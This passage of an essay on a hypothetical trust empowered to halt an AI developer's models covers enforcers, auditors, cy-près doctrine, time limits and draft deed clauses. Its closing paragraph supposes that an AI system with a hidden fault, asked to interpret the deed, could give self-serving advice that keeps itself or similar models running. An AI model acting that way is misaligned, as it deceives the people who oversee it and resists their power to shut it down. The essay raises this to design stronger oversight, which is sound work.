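The earlier model of turnover shows the value of better evidence. Suppose that trustees have abandoned the purpose, and that during a ten-year term the enforcer has an 80% chance of being loyal, a 50% chance of noticing the breach and a 50% chance of winning in court. Multiplying these invented figures gives r = 0.20. With d = 0.05, the trustees are faithful in 80% of terms in the long run. If better evidence raises the chance of noticing to 90%, r becomes 0.36 and the long-run share rises to 88%. A second, equally good enforcer would have the same effect only if the two succeed or fail independently, and two enforcers who both lack access to the developer's test results will miss the same breaches. The comparison suggests that a settlor should not pay for a second enforcer and neglect the evidence.

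Making enforcement fast is harder. The enforcer of the A Trust applied on 29 January 2024 and had approval on 12 February, which is quick for a court, but the trustee was the only other party. If the trustees and a developer fought the case, it could take months. The enforcer can ask for a temporary order, as Fisher did. Clause 3(e) of the deed can also help, because it lets any two trustees suspend a model for 30 days. If two trustees do so, the enforcer has that time to bring the other three to court while the model is off. If no trustee will act, the model keeps running until a judge intervenes. Giving the enforcer the power to suspend a model would close this gap, but it would also create another holder whom someone might capture.

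The enforcer also needs money, which cannot come through the people it supervises. Voisin Law's *Jersey Non-Charitable Purpose Trusts* explains that an enforcer in Jersey may not profit from the office unless the deed or the court allows it, so deeds usually provide for a professional's fees. At the 3% withdrawal rate used for the trustees' fund, a budget of $600,000 a year requires another $20 million. One serious lawsuit against a large developer could cost several years of that budget.

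Retaliation against an enforcer can be a lawsuit, a campaign to remove them, or a quiet threat to their future career. Cayman law gives enforcers the same protection and indemnity as trustees, which covers proper expenses but not lost job offers. The developer's own engineers are at greater risk of retaliation, and they may be the only people who know that it has withheld a test result. California's SB 53 (2025) protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or within the company. A private enforcer is neither an authority nor part of the company, so the developer would have to promise by contract not to punish staff who speak to one.

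### Auditors as a source of evidence

Outside auditors could supply much of this evidence without depending on brave employees. Their weakness is that the company they audit usually chooses and pays them. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit, although true emissions were typically higher. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

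The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. Also, a second inspector can check a pollution reading by measuring the pollution again, but nobody can check an estimate of a 0.5% chance of disaster that way. An auditor can still verify whether the developer ran a test, reported the result and kept the safeguards it described.

An AI developer that chooses and pays its own auditors would repeat the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. An audit of the developer's internal controls could still help an enforcer show that the trustees had relied on incomplete information. The audit would not replace a separate judgment about danger, and the enforcer would need a contractual right to read it.

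### The enforcer clause

The settlor's trust is in Delaware, so the island statutes do not apply to it. The fifth clause writes their most useful provisions into the deed:

*5. (a) Two enforcers shall make the trustees comply with this deed. Each may act alone. The settlor appoints the first two, for three and six years. After that a scientific academy named in this deed appoints one and a bar association named in it appoints the other, each for a single term of six years.*

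*(b) Clause 4(d) applies to enforcers. No enforcer may be a past or present trustee, or a relative, employee or business partner of one.*

*(c) Within seven days of making or receiving them, the trustees shall give both enforcers all estimates, evaluators' reports, minutes and reasons. The enforcers shall keep these confidential, except from each other, their advisers and the court.*

*(d) The trustees shall obtain three further promises from the developer: to show the enforcers its auditors' reports, to give an evaluator of their choice access to its models once a year, and not to punish anyone who gives them evidence.*

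*(e) An enforcer who has good reason to believe that the trustees are in breach shall tell them so in writing. If they do not correct the breach within seven days, the enforcer shall ask the Court of Chancery to make them do so. In an emergency the enforcer may go to court at once. Either enforcer may sue the other for neglecting these duties.*

*(f) The settlor gives the enforcers a separate fund, which pays them a fixed salary and covers the cost of any action they bring honestly, even if they lose.*

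*(g) Only the Court of Chancery may remove an enforcer. A removal does not end a case that the enforcer has begun. If either post is empty for 30 days, the trustees shall ask the court to fill it.*

Paragraph (a) gives the trustees, and the three universities that help choose them, no say in choosing the enforcers. A developer that wanted to keep the trust from acting against it would have to win over a majority of the trustees and both enforcers, whose terms end at different times. It could still seek influence by funding the academy's research or sending the bar association's members a lot of work. Because each enforcer can sue alone, they may also bring needless cases, and the trustees may halt a model just to avoid being sued.

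The duty in paragraph (e) covers every part of the deed, including parts that become outdated. If the figures in clause 3(b) no longer make sense in fifty years, loyal enforcers will still have to sue any trustees who ignore those figures.

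## Cy-près: changing a purpose that can no longer be carried out

Trustees who think the figures in clause 3(b) have become absurd cannot ignore them, because the enforcers would have to take the trustees to court. They need a lawful way to change the deed. Courts have long offered charities one, known as cy-près, from the Old French *cy près comme possible*, "as near as possible". When trustees can no longer carry out a charity's purpose, a court can replace it with a similar one.

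The idea is older than English trusts. Ryan (2023), in *An Historical and Empirical Analysis of the Cy-près Doctrine*, recounts a Roman case in which a donor left a city money for yearly games in his memory, but such games were illegal. The jurist Modestinus thought it unjust to return the money to the heirs. He advised the heirs and the city's leading citizens to look for a lawful way to preserve the donor's memory.

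England later had two kinds of cy-près. Judges tried to carry out the donor's intention, but the Crown could redirect some gifts without regard to it. In *Da Costa v De Pas* (1754), most of a bequest for the study of Jewish law went to teaching Christianity to children in a foundling hospital. American courts distrusted this royal power and at first rejected cy-près altogether. According to Ryan, they generally accepted the doctrine only in the twentieth century.

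### How a court changes a purpose

The court first asks whether the purpose has failed. Traditionally, this meant that the purpose had become impossible, impracticable or unlawful to carry out. Section 413 of the Uniform Trust Code, which Utah has enacted as the *Cy pres* section of the Utah Code, adds "wasteful". That addition mainly helps a charity that has more money than its purpose can use.

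English law allows a change of purpose more readily. Under the *Charities Act 2011*, a purpose can be changed if the trustees have fulfilled it as far as they can, if others have "adequately provided for" it, or if it no longer offers "a suitable and effective method of using the property". On the last ground, the court or the Charity Commission must consider the spirit of the gift and present social and economic conditions. The Act also obliges trustees to seek a change when the case requires one.

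The court then looks for a wider intention behind the donor's instructions. Suppose a woman leaves money to a school that later closes. If she cared about educating poor children, the money can go to another school, but if she cared only about that one school, the traditional rule usually returns the money to her heirs. Section 413 prevents that return in most cases. The West Virginia Code's version, in its *Cy pres* section, directs courts to follow the donor's charitable intention "whether it be general or specific".

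Finally, the court chooses a substitute. In England it must weigh the spirit of the original gift, the desirability of staying close to the old purpose, and the need for a purpose that works today. These factors can conflict, since the closest substitute may be nearly as outdated as the original.

### Changing the means and keeping the purpose

A court can use a different doctrine, called deviation, to change how trustees pursue a purpose without changing the purpose itself. If a deed required evaluators to test models on a type of computer that nobody makes any more, a court could let them use another. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Latimer Trust* (2013), deviation is available when following the deed is impossible or illegal, or when unforeseen circumstances mean that compliance would "defeat or substantially impair" the trust's purposes.

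Deviation is often easier to obtain than cy-près. The Iowa Code (2009) lets a court change a charity's purpose only if the purpose becomes impracticable, unlawful or impossible, but lets it change an administrative term that merely impairs the running of the trust. Trustees who want a new purpose therefore have a reason to describe it as a new means. Ryan finds that courts commonly confuse the two doctrines, which makes this relabeling easier.

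The threshold in clause 3(b) shows how hard it can be to tell a change of means from a change of purpose. Raising it from 0.5% to 0.6% would change the means. Raising it to 50% would leave the wording of the purpose in clause 3(a) intact, but the trustees would almost never have a duty to halt anything. A judge has to look at the effect of a change as well as its label, as in the dispute over whether the Barnes Foundation could move its art collection to Philadelphia.

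### A gift to end slavery, after abolition

Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist, died in 1861. He left $10,000 to a board of trustees, among them William Lloyd Garrison and Wendell Phillips, to spend on publications, lectures and other ways of turning public opinion against slavery until it ended. He left another $2,000 for people who escaped from slavery. His executor asked the court whether the gifts were valid. While the judges were considering the case, the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery.

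Some of Jackson's heirs then claimed the money, arguing that he had wanted to free the slaves, not to educate, feed or clothe them, and that the country had now freed them. In *Jackson v. Phillips* (1867), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court rejected this argument. It read the gift as having two aims, the moral education of the public and a better life for Black Americans, and held that abolition had completed neither. Jackson had also wanted his trustees to become a permanent organisation, which suggested that he did not expect their work to end with one event.

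The court relied on English cases about purposes that had become obsolete. When leprosy had almost disappeared from England, a hospital for lepers became a general infirmary that gave them priority. Two gifts to buy the freedom of slaves show how a donor's wording can limit the new use. In 1670 Lady Mico left £1,000 to redeem "poor slaves" without saying where, and after Britain abolished slavery the fund paid for schools for freed people in its colonies. Thomas Betton's gift of 1723 was for British slaves "in Turkey or Barbary", so the Lord Chancellor would not send the money to the colonies, and it went to charity schools in England and Wales.

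In Jackson's case, an official of the court heard proposals for a substitute purpose. Four of the seven active trustees wanted to give part of the $10,000 fund to an anti-slavery newspaper. The official thought a paper with at most 3,000 copies a week would do little for freed people, and recommended an organisation that ran schools for them in the South. The court agreed. It also assigned what was left of the smaller fund, about $1,050, to poor people of African descent in and around Boston, giving preference to those who had escaped from slavery.

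The four trustees, including Jackson's brother Edmund, refused to comply. They thought that at most $5,000 should go to the schools and the rest to winning Black Americans the vote, and that Jackson would have preferred this. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court removed all four in *Attorney General v. Garrison* (1869). It said that it could not reopen its earlier decree, and that a political campaign was not a charitable purpose anyway. It had already struck down Jackson's separate gift for women's suffrage on that second ground.

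The court followed Jackson's aims as it understood them, but it preferred its own view to that of people he had known and chosen. It may also have picked the schools partly because charity law ruled out the alternative. A non-charitable trust would avoid that restriction but not the larger problem, which is that once a judge has chosen a substitute, trustees who remember what the founder wanted can lose their posts for acting on it.

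### A fortune for Marin County

Beryl Buck of Marin County, California, just north of San Francisco, died in 1975 and left most of her estate to care for the county's needy and for other charitable, religious or educational purposes there. The estate consisted largely of shares in a small oil company. The tax authorities accepted a value of about $11.7 million, but in 1979 Shell bought the shares for $253 million. *The Buck Trust* (Dale, 1987) describes Marin as the second-wealthiest county in the United States at the time.

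The San Francisco Foundation, which distributed the money, served five counties. It soon came under "tremendous pressure" from groups outside Marin, according to its own account, *The Unique Challenge of the Buck Trust*. The foundation's rules let its distribution committee change a donor's purpose without going to court, but only by a unanimous vote. In January 1984 four members voted for a change, two against, and one abstained. Buck's lawyer later testified that he would not have recommended the foundation if he had known the committee had this power.

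The foundation then asked a court to let it spend some of the income in the other four counties. It argued that the size of the fund and the greater needs nearby made the restriction "impracticable", "inexpedient" and "inefficient". It did not claim that Marin had no charitable needs left, or that spending the money there was impossible or illegal.

The trial began in February 1986 and went badly for the foundation from the start. Judge Homer Thompson excluded evidence about needs in other counties. To prove inefficiency, the foundation's staff had to criticise grants they had praised for years, which infuriated the groups that had received them. In July the foundation withdrew its request and asked to resign as trustee. Some objectors continued, so the judge still had to rule, and in August he held that cy-près did not apply. He found that Buck had meant the money for Marin whatever it turned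 out to be worth. By then the trust had spent more than $12 million on lawyers.

Dale thinks the foundation lost because it was asking for more than existing law allowed and needed a higher court to change it, though press reports blamed the exclusion of evidence. Nobody appealed, so the ruling is one trial judge's decision and not binding precedent. It is consistent with *Jackson v. Phillips*, which bars courts from altering a gift for "policy or convenience" while trustees can still follow the donor's directions. Buck's trustees could still follow her directions, unlike the trustees in *Jackson*.

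Following the will's wording protected Buck's choice from a trustee that thought it had a better idea, but it may not have given her what she would have wanted. John Simon, a Yale law professor, argued that the gift had grown so out of proportion to the area it served that a court should ask whether she would have shared it. The will required trustees to spend the money in Marin, but the spending could also benefit people elsewhere. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Charity Groups Vying for Buck’s $438-Million Fund*, the judge later heard 21 proposals for projects that would benefit "all humankind".

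### Trusts that are not charities

Courts developed cy-près for charities and do not apply it to private trusts. A non-charitable purpose trust can use something similar only where a statute allows it. Heape explains that under the Guernsey and Jersey laws, the enforcer can ask the court for a new purpose. In the Cayman Islands, according to Mourant's *Cayman Islands*, a STAR trust can be changed under its own terms if they allow it, and otherwise the trustee must apply to the court. A loyal enforcer can therefore start the process in Guernsey or Jersey, but trustees in the Cayman Islands might never apply to the court if they have been captured.

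| | When the purpose can change | Covers non-charitable purpose trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Trust Code, section 413 | It is unlawful, impracticable, impossible or wasteful | No |
| England | It is fulfilled, provided for by others, or no longer suitable and effective, among other grounds | No |
| Guernsey and Jersey | It is fulfilled, or trustees cannot carry it out, or cannot do so effectively | Yes |
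| Cayman Islands (STAR) | It is impossible, impracticable, unlawful, against public policy, or so outdated that it fails the trust's general intent | Yes |
| Delaware | It is unconstitutional, or the trust no longer serves any purpose | Yes |

Delaware, where the example trust is based, has extended cy-près to non-charitable purposes since 2007, but on narrow grounds. Its first cy-près statute, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Chapter 35, Part IV, Title 12*, let courts act when a charitable purpose became "impossible or impractical of fulfillment". The present section 3541, in the Delaware Code's *Administration of charitable trusts or noncharitable purpose trusts; cy pres rule* (2023), omits those words. Cy-près now applies only if the purpose is unlawful under the state or federal constitution, or if the trust no longer serves any charitable or non-charitable purpose. The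 court must then modify or end the trust in a way that fits the settlor's purposes, unless the deed provides otherwise.

*Latimer* shows how strict this is. In 1924 Mary Latimer gave $5,000 to maintain two burial plots. By 2013 the fund was worth about $500,000, and the plots had needed only one payment, of $13,070.50, in ten years. The cemetery, which had 22,000 other burials and was losing money, asked for 3% of the fund every year, and the bank that acted as trustee supported the request. The judge refused it, declining to be "an equitable Robin Hood", and noted that Delaware's legislature had not made waste or excessive funding a ground for change. Burial trusts fall outside section 3541, so these remarks were not essential to the decision, but they are a good guide to how the court reads the section.

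The case also shows why somebody should oppose every application. The trustee and the party that wanted the money were on the same side, and their petition did not cite the statute and earlier decisions that went against them, so the judge had to raise the question himself.

Delaware offers a much easier route while the settlor is alive. Section 3342 of the Delaware Code, *Modification of trust by consent while trustor is living* (2025), lets the settlor and everyone with an office in the trust agree to rewrite any term, even if this violates a material purpose. Ordinary beneficiaries would also have to consent, but a purpose trust has none. Since August 2025, a law from the Delaware General Assembly has required every serving enforcer to consent, which is no protection if both posts are empty. If the settlor has lost mental capacity, a guardian can sign for them with the approval of the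 court that supervises the guardian. The deed can exclude this route, but only expressly.

Trustees may have another way to change administrative terms. Morris Nichols explains that, since July 2026, trustees who merge two trusts can choose which deed governs the merged trust. They can create an empty trust with terms they prefer, merge it into the old one and adopt the new deed. Section 3541 should stop them from replacing the founding purpose this way, but they might replace the rules on evaluators or successors.

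### New systems, a new regulator and a higher cost

Suppose the developer replaces its language models with a system that works differently, and says the new system is not an "AI model" under the deed. A judge might read the phrase broadly, which would make cy-près unnecessary. If the judge reads it narrowly, the trust still has a purpose while any old model is running, so section 3541 does not apply. Once the developer retires the last old model, the trust serves no purpose and the court can revise it. The leper hospital is a helpful precedent because the need for protection remained after the threat changed.

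Revising the purpose might achieve nothing, though, because the trustees' property here is a set of promises from the developer. Cy-près lets a court change what the trustees must do with those promises, but it doesn't let the court make the developer promise more. If the developer agreed to halt only "AI models" in the narrow sense, trustees with a wider purpose would still have no right to stop the new system. The settlor therefore has to define the term broadly in the promises before the developer signs.

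Captured trustees could accept the developer's narrow reading and claim that the trust's work is done, much as Jackson's heirs did. They could also ask for a harmless substitute purpose, such as publishing an annual report on AI safety.

If a government regulator took over the same task, the trust's purpose would open to revision most easily in England, provided the trust were a charity, because others might then have adequately provided for that purpose. In Delaware the takeover would not allow revision, because the trust would still serve its purpose alongside the regulator. A statute giving the regulator the sole right to halt models could make the trustees' orders unlawful, but it might still not allow revision in Delaware, because section 3541 mentions only purposes that are unlawful under a constitution.

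This change would let captured trustees use a new agency as a respectable excuse to say that the public no longer needs them, even if the agency were weak or captured itself. The change would also be hard to undo, since a later government could abolish the agency after the trustees had given up the developer's promises. Loyal trustees can use the agency's test results in their own estimates without giving up anything.

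The cost of halting may also rise sharply, as in the earlier example where it went from $50 billion to $500 billion. The Buck ruling suggests that this would not justify changing the purpose, because the trustees could still halt a model. The word "wasteful" in section 413 probably would not justify a change either, since it concerns surplus money, and Delaware's statute omits the word. Deviation is a more serious possibility. If hospitals relied on a model so heavily that a sudden halt would kill patients, following clause 3(b) to the letter could defeat the purpose of protecting the public, and a court might allow a gradual halt instead.

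Cost is the most tempting pretext of the three because the figures would be real and the developer would gladly supply them. The settlor can weaken this pretext by showing in the deed that they foresaw the cost. In *Latimer*, the judge refused deviation partly because Mary Latimer had anticipated threats to the graves and provided for them. Dale suggests that Buck's will could have said "I really mean it!" or stated that the Marin restriction applied whatever the estate was worth.

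Trustees can also create the conditions used to justify a change. In the Buck case, the evidence that the restriction was inefficient came from the body that wanted to escape it. Captured trustees could let their staff leave, hire weak evaluators and then tell a judge that assessing modern AI systems had become impracticable. A court should ask whether a competent trustee would have the same difficulty.

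### Too much change or too little

Some critics complain that courts stretch cy-près to suit modern tastes, and others that courts apply it too rarely. Ryan studied published American cases up to 2019 and found evidence for both. Courts gradually became more willing to use the doctrine, and were more likely to use it for educational and medical trusts. They also misapplied it, changing some purposes that had not failed and refusing to change some that had. However, published cases are mostly contested ones, so they may not be typical. Courts may also have changed more purposes over the years because more old trusts had become obsolete.

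People often argue that changing charitable purposes too freely will discourage giving. Dale knew of no data on this in 1987, although researchers could have checked whether donations fell after Britain greatly widened the doctrine in 1960. Setting aside $500,000 for two graves is a waste, and judges who require a purpose to fail strictly before they will change it will leave many trusts like that in place.

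For shutdown authority, the danger of too much change is greater. A charity that moves its money to the wrong cause usually still does some good, but trustees who obtain a weaker purpose may permanently release the developer from control. Under the Charities Act, once a court has altered a purpose, the next court treats the altered version as the original. A series of small changes, each approved by a court, can therefore take the purpose far from what the founder wrote.

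Too little change would leave later trustees with tests that no longer detect danger, but this is mostly a problem with the means of carrying out the purpose. The settlor can accept Delaware's strict rule for the purpose itself and give the trustees a supervised way to update everything else.

### The amendment clause

The settlor adds a sixth clause:

*6. (a) The settlor expects that the developer may build new kinds of AI system, that a government may gain the power to halt them, and that halting them may become far more expensive. None of these is in itself a reason to change or end the purpose in clause 3(a).*

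*(b) In this deed and in all the developer's promises, "AI model" includes any artificial system, however it works and whatever its maker calls it, that does tasks for which people have used AI models.*

*(c) Nobody, including the settlor, may modify this deed under section 3342 or section 3338 of title 12 of the Delaware Code, or by any other agreement. The trustees may not merge this trust with another, transfer its property to another trust, or release the developer from a promise.*

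*(d) Four trustees may change clauses 3(b) to 5 if the Court of Chancery approves. They must prove that the existing terms put the public in more danger than the new ones would, and that no smaller change would be enough. The court shall compare the new terms with this deed as the settlor signed it, not with a later version. Either enforcer may ask the court to make such a change if the trustees will not.*

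*(e) The trustees shall give the enforcers their evidence 90 days before they apply. If neither enforcer opposes the change, the trustees shall ask the court to appoint a lawyer to argue against it. The old terms remain in force until the court decides.*

*(f) The settlor's general intention is to protect the public from dangerous AI systems that the developer builds or runs. If section 3541 of the same title ever applies, the trust shall continue for that purpose.*

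Section 3338, which paragraph (c) also excludes, lets people with an interest in a trust settle questions about it by private agreement.

Paragraph (d) does not let the trustees raise the 0.5% threshold merely because halts have become expensive. They would have to show that halts at that level endanger people, for example by shutting down hospitals. The settlor may regret this if the economic damage becomes enormous, but paragraph (c) prevents the settlor from correcting the mistake by agreement, even while alive. The developer might also refuse to sign a promise as broad as paragraph (b), which covers systems nobody has yet imagined.

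Under these terms, the purpose could outlast every model, company rule and regulator that the settlor knew. The deed does not yet include a term for when the purpose should end.

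## How long the binding should last

The settlor of the example trust could let the deed run for ever, set an end date, or let later people decide whether to keep it. Eighteenth- and nineteenth-century critics objected that charitable endowments let the dead govern the living. The same objection could be made against a trust that can switch off a company's products a century after the settlor's death.

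### The case against control by the dead

Thomas Jefferson made the broadest claim, that every law and constitution should expire after 19 years. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (1789), he argued that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but may not burden it for the next. Using a French mortality table, he calculated that half of the adults alive on any given day would be dead within 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years. He set the limit there because most of the people who could have agreed to a law would be dead by then. He applied the principle to hereditary offices and to land given in perpetuity to churches, hospitals and colleges.

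Jefferson argued that the living can't rely on repeal to remove laws they dislike, because factions, bribery and private interests make it much harder than it sounds. But the same obstacles can prevent a renewal. If a shutdown trust lapsed unless somebody renewed it, the developer could end it just by blocking the renewal.

*Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* quotes Madison's reply that the dead leave improvements as well as land, and that the living who benefit from them owe something in return. Madison also feared that a government with an expiry date might lapse by accident. Protection from a dangerous technology could count as such an improvement, but it is an awkward example because later generations cannot decline it and may not agree that they need it.

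Another argument is that founders cannot see far enough ahead. In *Foundation* (1757), an article for Diderot's *Encyclopédie*, the French economist Turgot gave the example of refuges for repentant prostitutes. The founders required applicants to prove that they had led a debauched life, so that no one else could use the money, but this did nothing about the causes of prostitution. Turgot argued that even a useful foundation becomes useless or harmful as society changes, and that it survives because some people still profit from it.

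In *Corporation and Church Property* (1833), John Stuart Mill pointed out that English law inconsistently assumed a landowner could not know how best to divide his property among his descendants thirty years later, yet let him decide how to educate children five hundred years later. The argument about limited foresight applies strongly to the figures in clause 3(b), since nobody can know whether a 0.5% threshold will make sense in 2150. It applies less to the purpose of protecting the public.

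Turgot also argued that permanent bodies come to serve themselves. A first-time visitor to a hospital ward feels horror and pity, while the staff walk about indifferently and chat. Inspectors do not solve the problem, because they may be just as lazy or may share in the profits, so somebody has to supervise them too. The two enforcers of the example trust can sue each other, which shortens this chain of supervisors but does not remove the problem.

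English schools later provided plenty of evidence for his view. The *Memoir of Lord Hobhouse* (1905) describes what a government inquiry found in the 1860s. One endowed school had an income of £792 a year, but its headmaster taught only three pupils. Another had turned its large dormitory into a billiard room.

Arthur Hobhouse, the subject of the memoir, was one of three commissioners appointed to reform these schools. In 1871 the commissioners tried to merge Emanuel Hospital in London, which educated about sixty children, with other charities to create three schools for 300 pupils each. The City's aldermen, who chose the children, would have lost most of their control. They resisted in the founder's name, and the House of Lords rejected the plan by eight votes. The aldermen may have sincerely believed, as they said, that the money was for the destitute and not for talented pupils. But their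 case shows how easily holders can present defending their own position as loyalty to a founder.

In lectures he collected in *The Dead Hand* (1880), Hobhouse argued that a living person who spends money on an eccentric public project has reason to think carefully, because they risk ridicule and failure, while a person who leaves instructions in a will risks nothing. One of his examples was Thomas Nash, who left £50 a year for the bell-ringers of Bath Abbey to ring mournfully on his wedding anniversary and merrily on the anniversary of his death, to celebrate his release from his wife. The settlor of a shutdown trust is in a similar position, because they will probably be dead when a halt ruins somebody's business.

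### How much the critics would have allowed

Turgot wanted governments to be free to redirect or abolish old foundations. He preferred voluntary associations, whose members stop paying when the need ends. Mill replied that the abuses arose because nobody had provided for changing the foundations, not because foundations existed. He would have protected a founder's wishes during the founder's life and for as long afterwards as a prudent person could foresee. One of his reasons was that improvements always begin as minority opinions, so a majority should not be able to suppress every project it dislikes.

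Hobhouse challenged Mill's supporters to name one valuable discovery in 250 years that had depended on a dead person's conditions, and said he had never found one. That challenge is hard to apply to a shutdown trust because the trust works more like insurance than like an experiment, and if it prevents a disaster, there may be no visible result.

Most of Hobhouse's allies still accepted some period of control. One judge proposed that a founder's scheme should last for the lifetime of a living person plus 21 years, and the politician Robert Lowe proposed 21 years. Lord Lyttelton, another of the commissioners, rejected perpetual trusts but allowed founders control "for a reasonable term", as The Spectator reported in 1874. Lowe's term is close to Jefferson's 19 years, and a shutdown trust of that length would expire before a danger that appears in fifty years. The judge's term could cover such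 a danger, depending on whose lifetime the founder chose.

### Binding oneself and binding others

The best-known defence of lasting constraints is the philosopher Jon Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Elster used this story to argue that a person who expects to be weak at a particular moment can rationally remove the choice in advance. He suggested that societies might do the same through constitutions.

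An AI developer fits this description well, because its managers may know that they will find it hard to stop a profitable model while rivals are catching up. Anthropic was able to release itself from its unconditional promise to pause, and did so in February 2026. A promise to independent trustees is harder to escape.

Elster later doubted that the comparison works for groups. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he accepted the criticism that people in politics mostly try to bind others, not themselves. A majority may write a constitution to restrain its opponents, and the people it restrains most are often not yet born. Societies also tend to write constitutions during crises, when the drafters may be less calm than the people who will have to obey them. A settlor who drafts a deed after a frightening AI incident could likewise be less calm than the future holders it binds.

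These doubts affect the people in the example trust differently. The trustees accept their office voluntarily and can resign. The developer binds itself, and anyone who later buys its shares can read the promises first. But the public never agreed to the 2026 deed, even though some people may lose access to a medical or educational system because of it and the trustees may fail to protect others. Jefferson's objection is therefore strongest on behalf of the public, so any right to end the trust should belong to the public, not the developer.

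### Whether a power to stop leaves more options

A defender of the trust could also say that a power to stop restricts later generations less than a power to direct. The trustees cannot tell the developer what to build or whom to serve, and everyone can ignore the founder's opinions until the trustees use their power. After a temporary halt, people can still decide to run the model, but they cannot reverse a disaster that kills millions.

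This reply works when trustees halt a model to gain time, which preserves options, but a permanent halt can destroy them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $100 billion. Halting it costs $20 billion a year, and one year of research would reveal whether it is dangerous. A one-year halt then has an expected cost of about $24 billion, including the small chance that the model has to stay off permanently. A permanent halt without any research costs $400 billion at a 5% discount rate, four times the expected loss it avoids.

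Real halts are also less reversible than the example suggests. The developer may go bankrupt, its staff may leave, and patients may die for lack of a drug that the model would have helped to find. Rivals with worse safeguards may take its customers. Trustees can also use the threat of a halt to control the developer's other decisions. Clause 3(a) forbids that, but a private threat would be hard to prove.

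The reply therefore supports limiting the length of each halt more than limiting the life of the trust. The deed currently lets three trustees suspend a model without any end date. It also has a gap in clause 3(b), which requires trustees to judge how likely a model is to cause a disaster in the next twelve months. A model that is switched off is very unlikely to cause one, so trustees who read the clause literally could lift a suspension because the suspension itself had lowered the risk.

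### Time limits as tools

English judges developed the rule against perpetuities to stop families from tying up property forever. The traditional rule allows control for the lifetime of someone already alive plus 21 years. Charities are largely exempt. Many American states have since abolished the rule or greatly extended the period, and Delaware sets no limit on a trust like the example. Robert Sitkoff and Max Schanzenbach estimated in *Jurisdictional Competition for Trust Funds* (2005) that about $100 billion in trust assets had moved to states that abolished the rule. The states acted mainly to attract this business, so their laws are poor evidence that anyone has answered Jefferson's objection.

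A perpetual trust gives nobody a reason to wait for it to end, but it keeps a captured body in office indefinitely. The trust needs a contract that lasts as long. American courts are often reluctant to read a contract as perpetual, and if a contract states no duration, many let either side end it after reasonable notice. The developer's promises in clause 2 state no duration, so a later management could try to cancel them by letter.

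A fixed expiry date eventually removes a captured body, but it is mainly a substitute for good enforcement. Suppose that an unfaithful trust does as much harm each year as a faithful one does good, because the public relies on protection that does not exist. The trust is then worth keeping only while it is more likely than not to be faithful. If it has a 0.5% chance each year of losing its purpose and nobody can correct it, it stops being worth keeping after about 138 years. If the chance is 2%, this happens after about 34 years. With the better rate of correction in the earlier model of turnover, the chance of being faithful settles at 67%, so the trust remains worth keeping indefinitely.

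People would also behave differently as the end date approached. A developer with a dangerous model could postpone its release until the trust ended. It would have less reason to give the trustees good information in the final years, since they would have little time left to act on it. Some trustees might order a halt while they still could, and others might avoid a fight over a power that was about to expire. An enforcer would hesitate to start a lawsuit that would take two years if the trust had only one year left.

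Spend-down foundations avoid part of this problem by giving away all their money before they close. John Olin, an American manufacturer of chemicals and ammunition, feared that later trustees would turn against his support for free enterprise, so he wanted his foundation to spend everything within about a generation of his death. He died in 1982, and the foundation closed in 2005 after giving away roughly $370 million, according to John J. Miller's *A Gift of Freedom* (2005). People who had known Olin could run it almost to the end. Staff may leave early or rush the last grants, but the recipients still have the money by the closing date. Trustees of a shutdown power have nothing to give away, and the developer is the one who benefits when their term ends.

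Periodic renewal lets later people judge the trust on its record, but it gives power to whoever decides on renewal. The US Congress used it for independent counsels, who investigated senior officials under a 1978 law that lapsed unless Congress renewed it. The law lapsed in 1992, after an investigation of the Reagan administration had angered Republicans. Congress revived it in 1994 and let it lapse for good in 1999, after the investigation of Bill Clinton. By then many people in both parties thought the counsels had too much freedom, so ending the law may have been right. But a holder who sees this pattern will learn to avoid offending the people who vote on renewal, especially in the year before the vote.

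New York uses the opposite default. Its constitution stays in force unless voters act, and every twenty years they vote on whether to hold a convention to revise it. In 2017, about 83% of those who voted on the question said no. This default makes it harder to end a useful but unpopular power through delay, although it also lets a bad one continue if people are indifferent.

### AI as the preserver of a purpose

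Everything so far assumes that institutions forget. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could change this. They write in their summary, *AGI and lock-in*, that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any mental work a human can, would make it feasible to preserve detailed goals perfectly. Institutions built on it could then pursue those goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

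The argument rests on differences between computers and people. Trustees age and pass on their understanding imperfectly. Operators can copy a digital system exactly and compare the copies to detect errors. In a new situation, they can consult a stored system that understands the goal in depth, instead of arguing over a few sentences in a deed. Such a system could also do the institution's work, so the institution would not need new staff, who might bring different values.

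The conclusion depends on large assumptions. Somebody has to give the system the right goal, and the institution has to be strong enough to defeat every outside threat. The three authors imagine that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create and protect it. In *Weak point in "most important century"* on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky listed a similar argument of his own among the weakest points of his case and called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". The 2022 report is much more thorough, but it still describes what would be technically possible, not what is likely.

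Five trustees with a contract have no such protection, because whoever runs their AI system could retrain, replace or ignore it. A weaker version of the idea is still practical, in which the settlor records hundreds of hours of conversation and later trustees question an AI system trained on the recordings. This would supplement the ten written cases in clause 4(g).

Better preservation would weaken Turgot's argument about the loss of a body's original spirit, but strengthen his argument about founders' mistakes. A body that never forgot its purpose would also keep every mistake its founder had made, whereas human trustees sometimes drift away from an error. The settlor should therefore use such a system to show later trustees what the founder thought, and let them decide whether the reasoning still holds.

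### AI as the interpreter of a power to halt AI

If the trustees ask an AI system whether the deed requires them to halt an AI model, they cannot tell from its advice whether the system is trustworthy. The advice is useful if it is, but a system with the kind of hidden fault that the trust exists to catch may interpret the deed in a way that keeps itself or similar models running.

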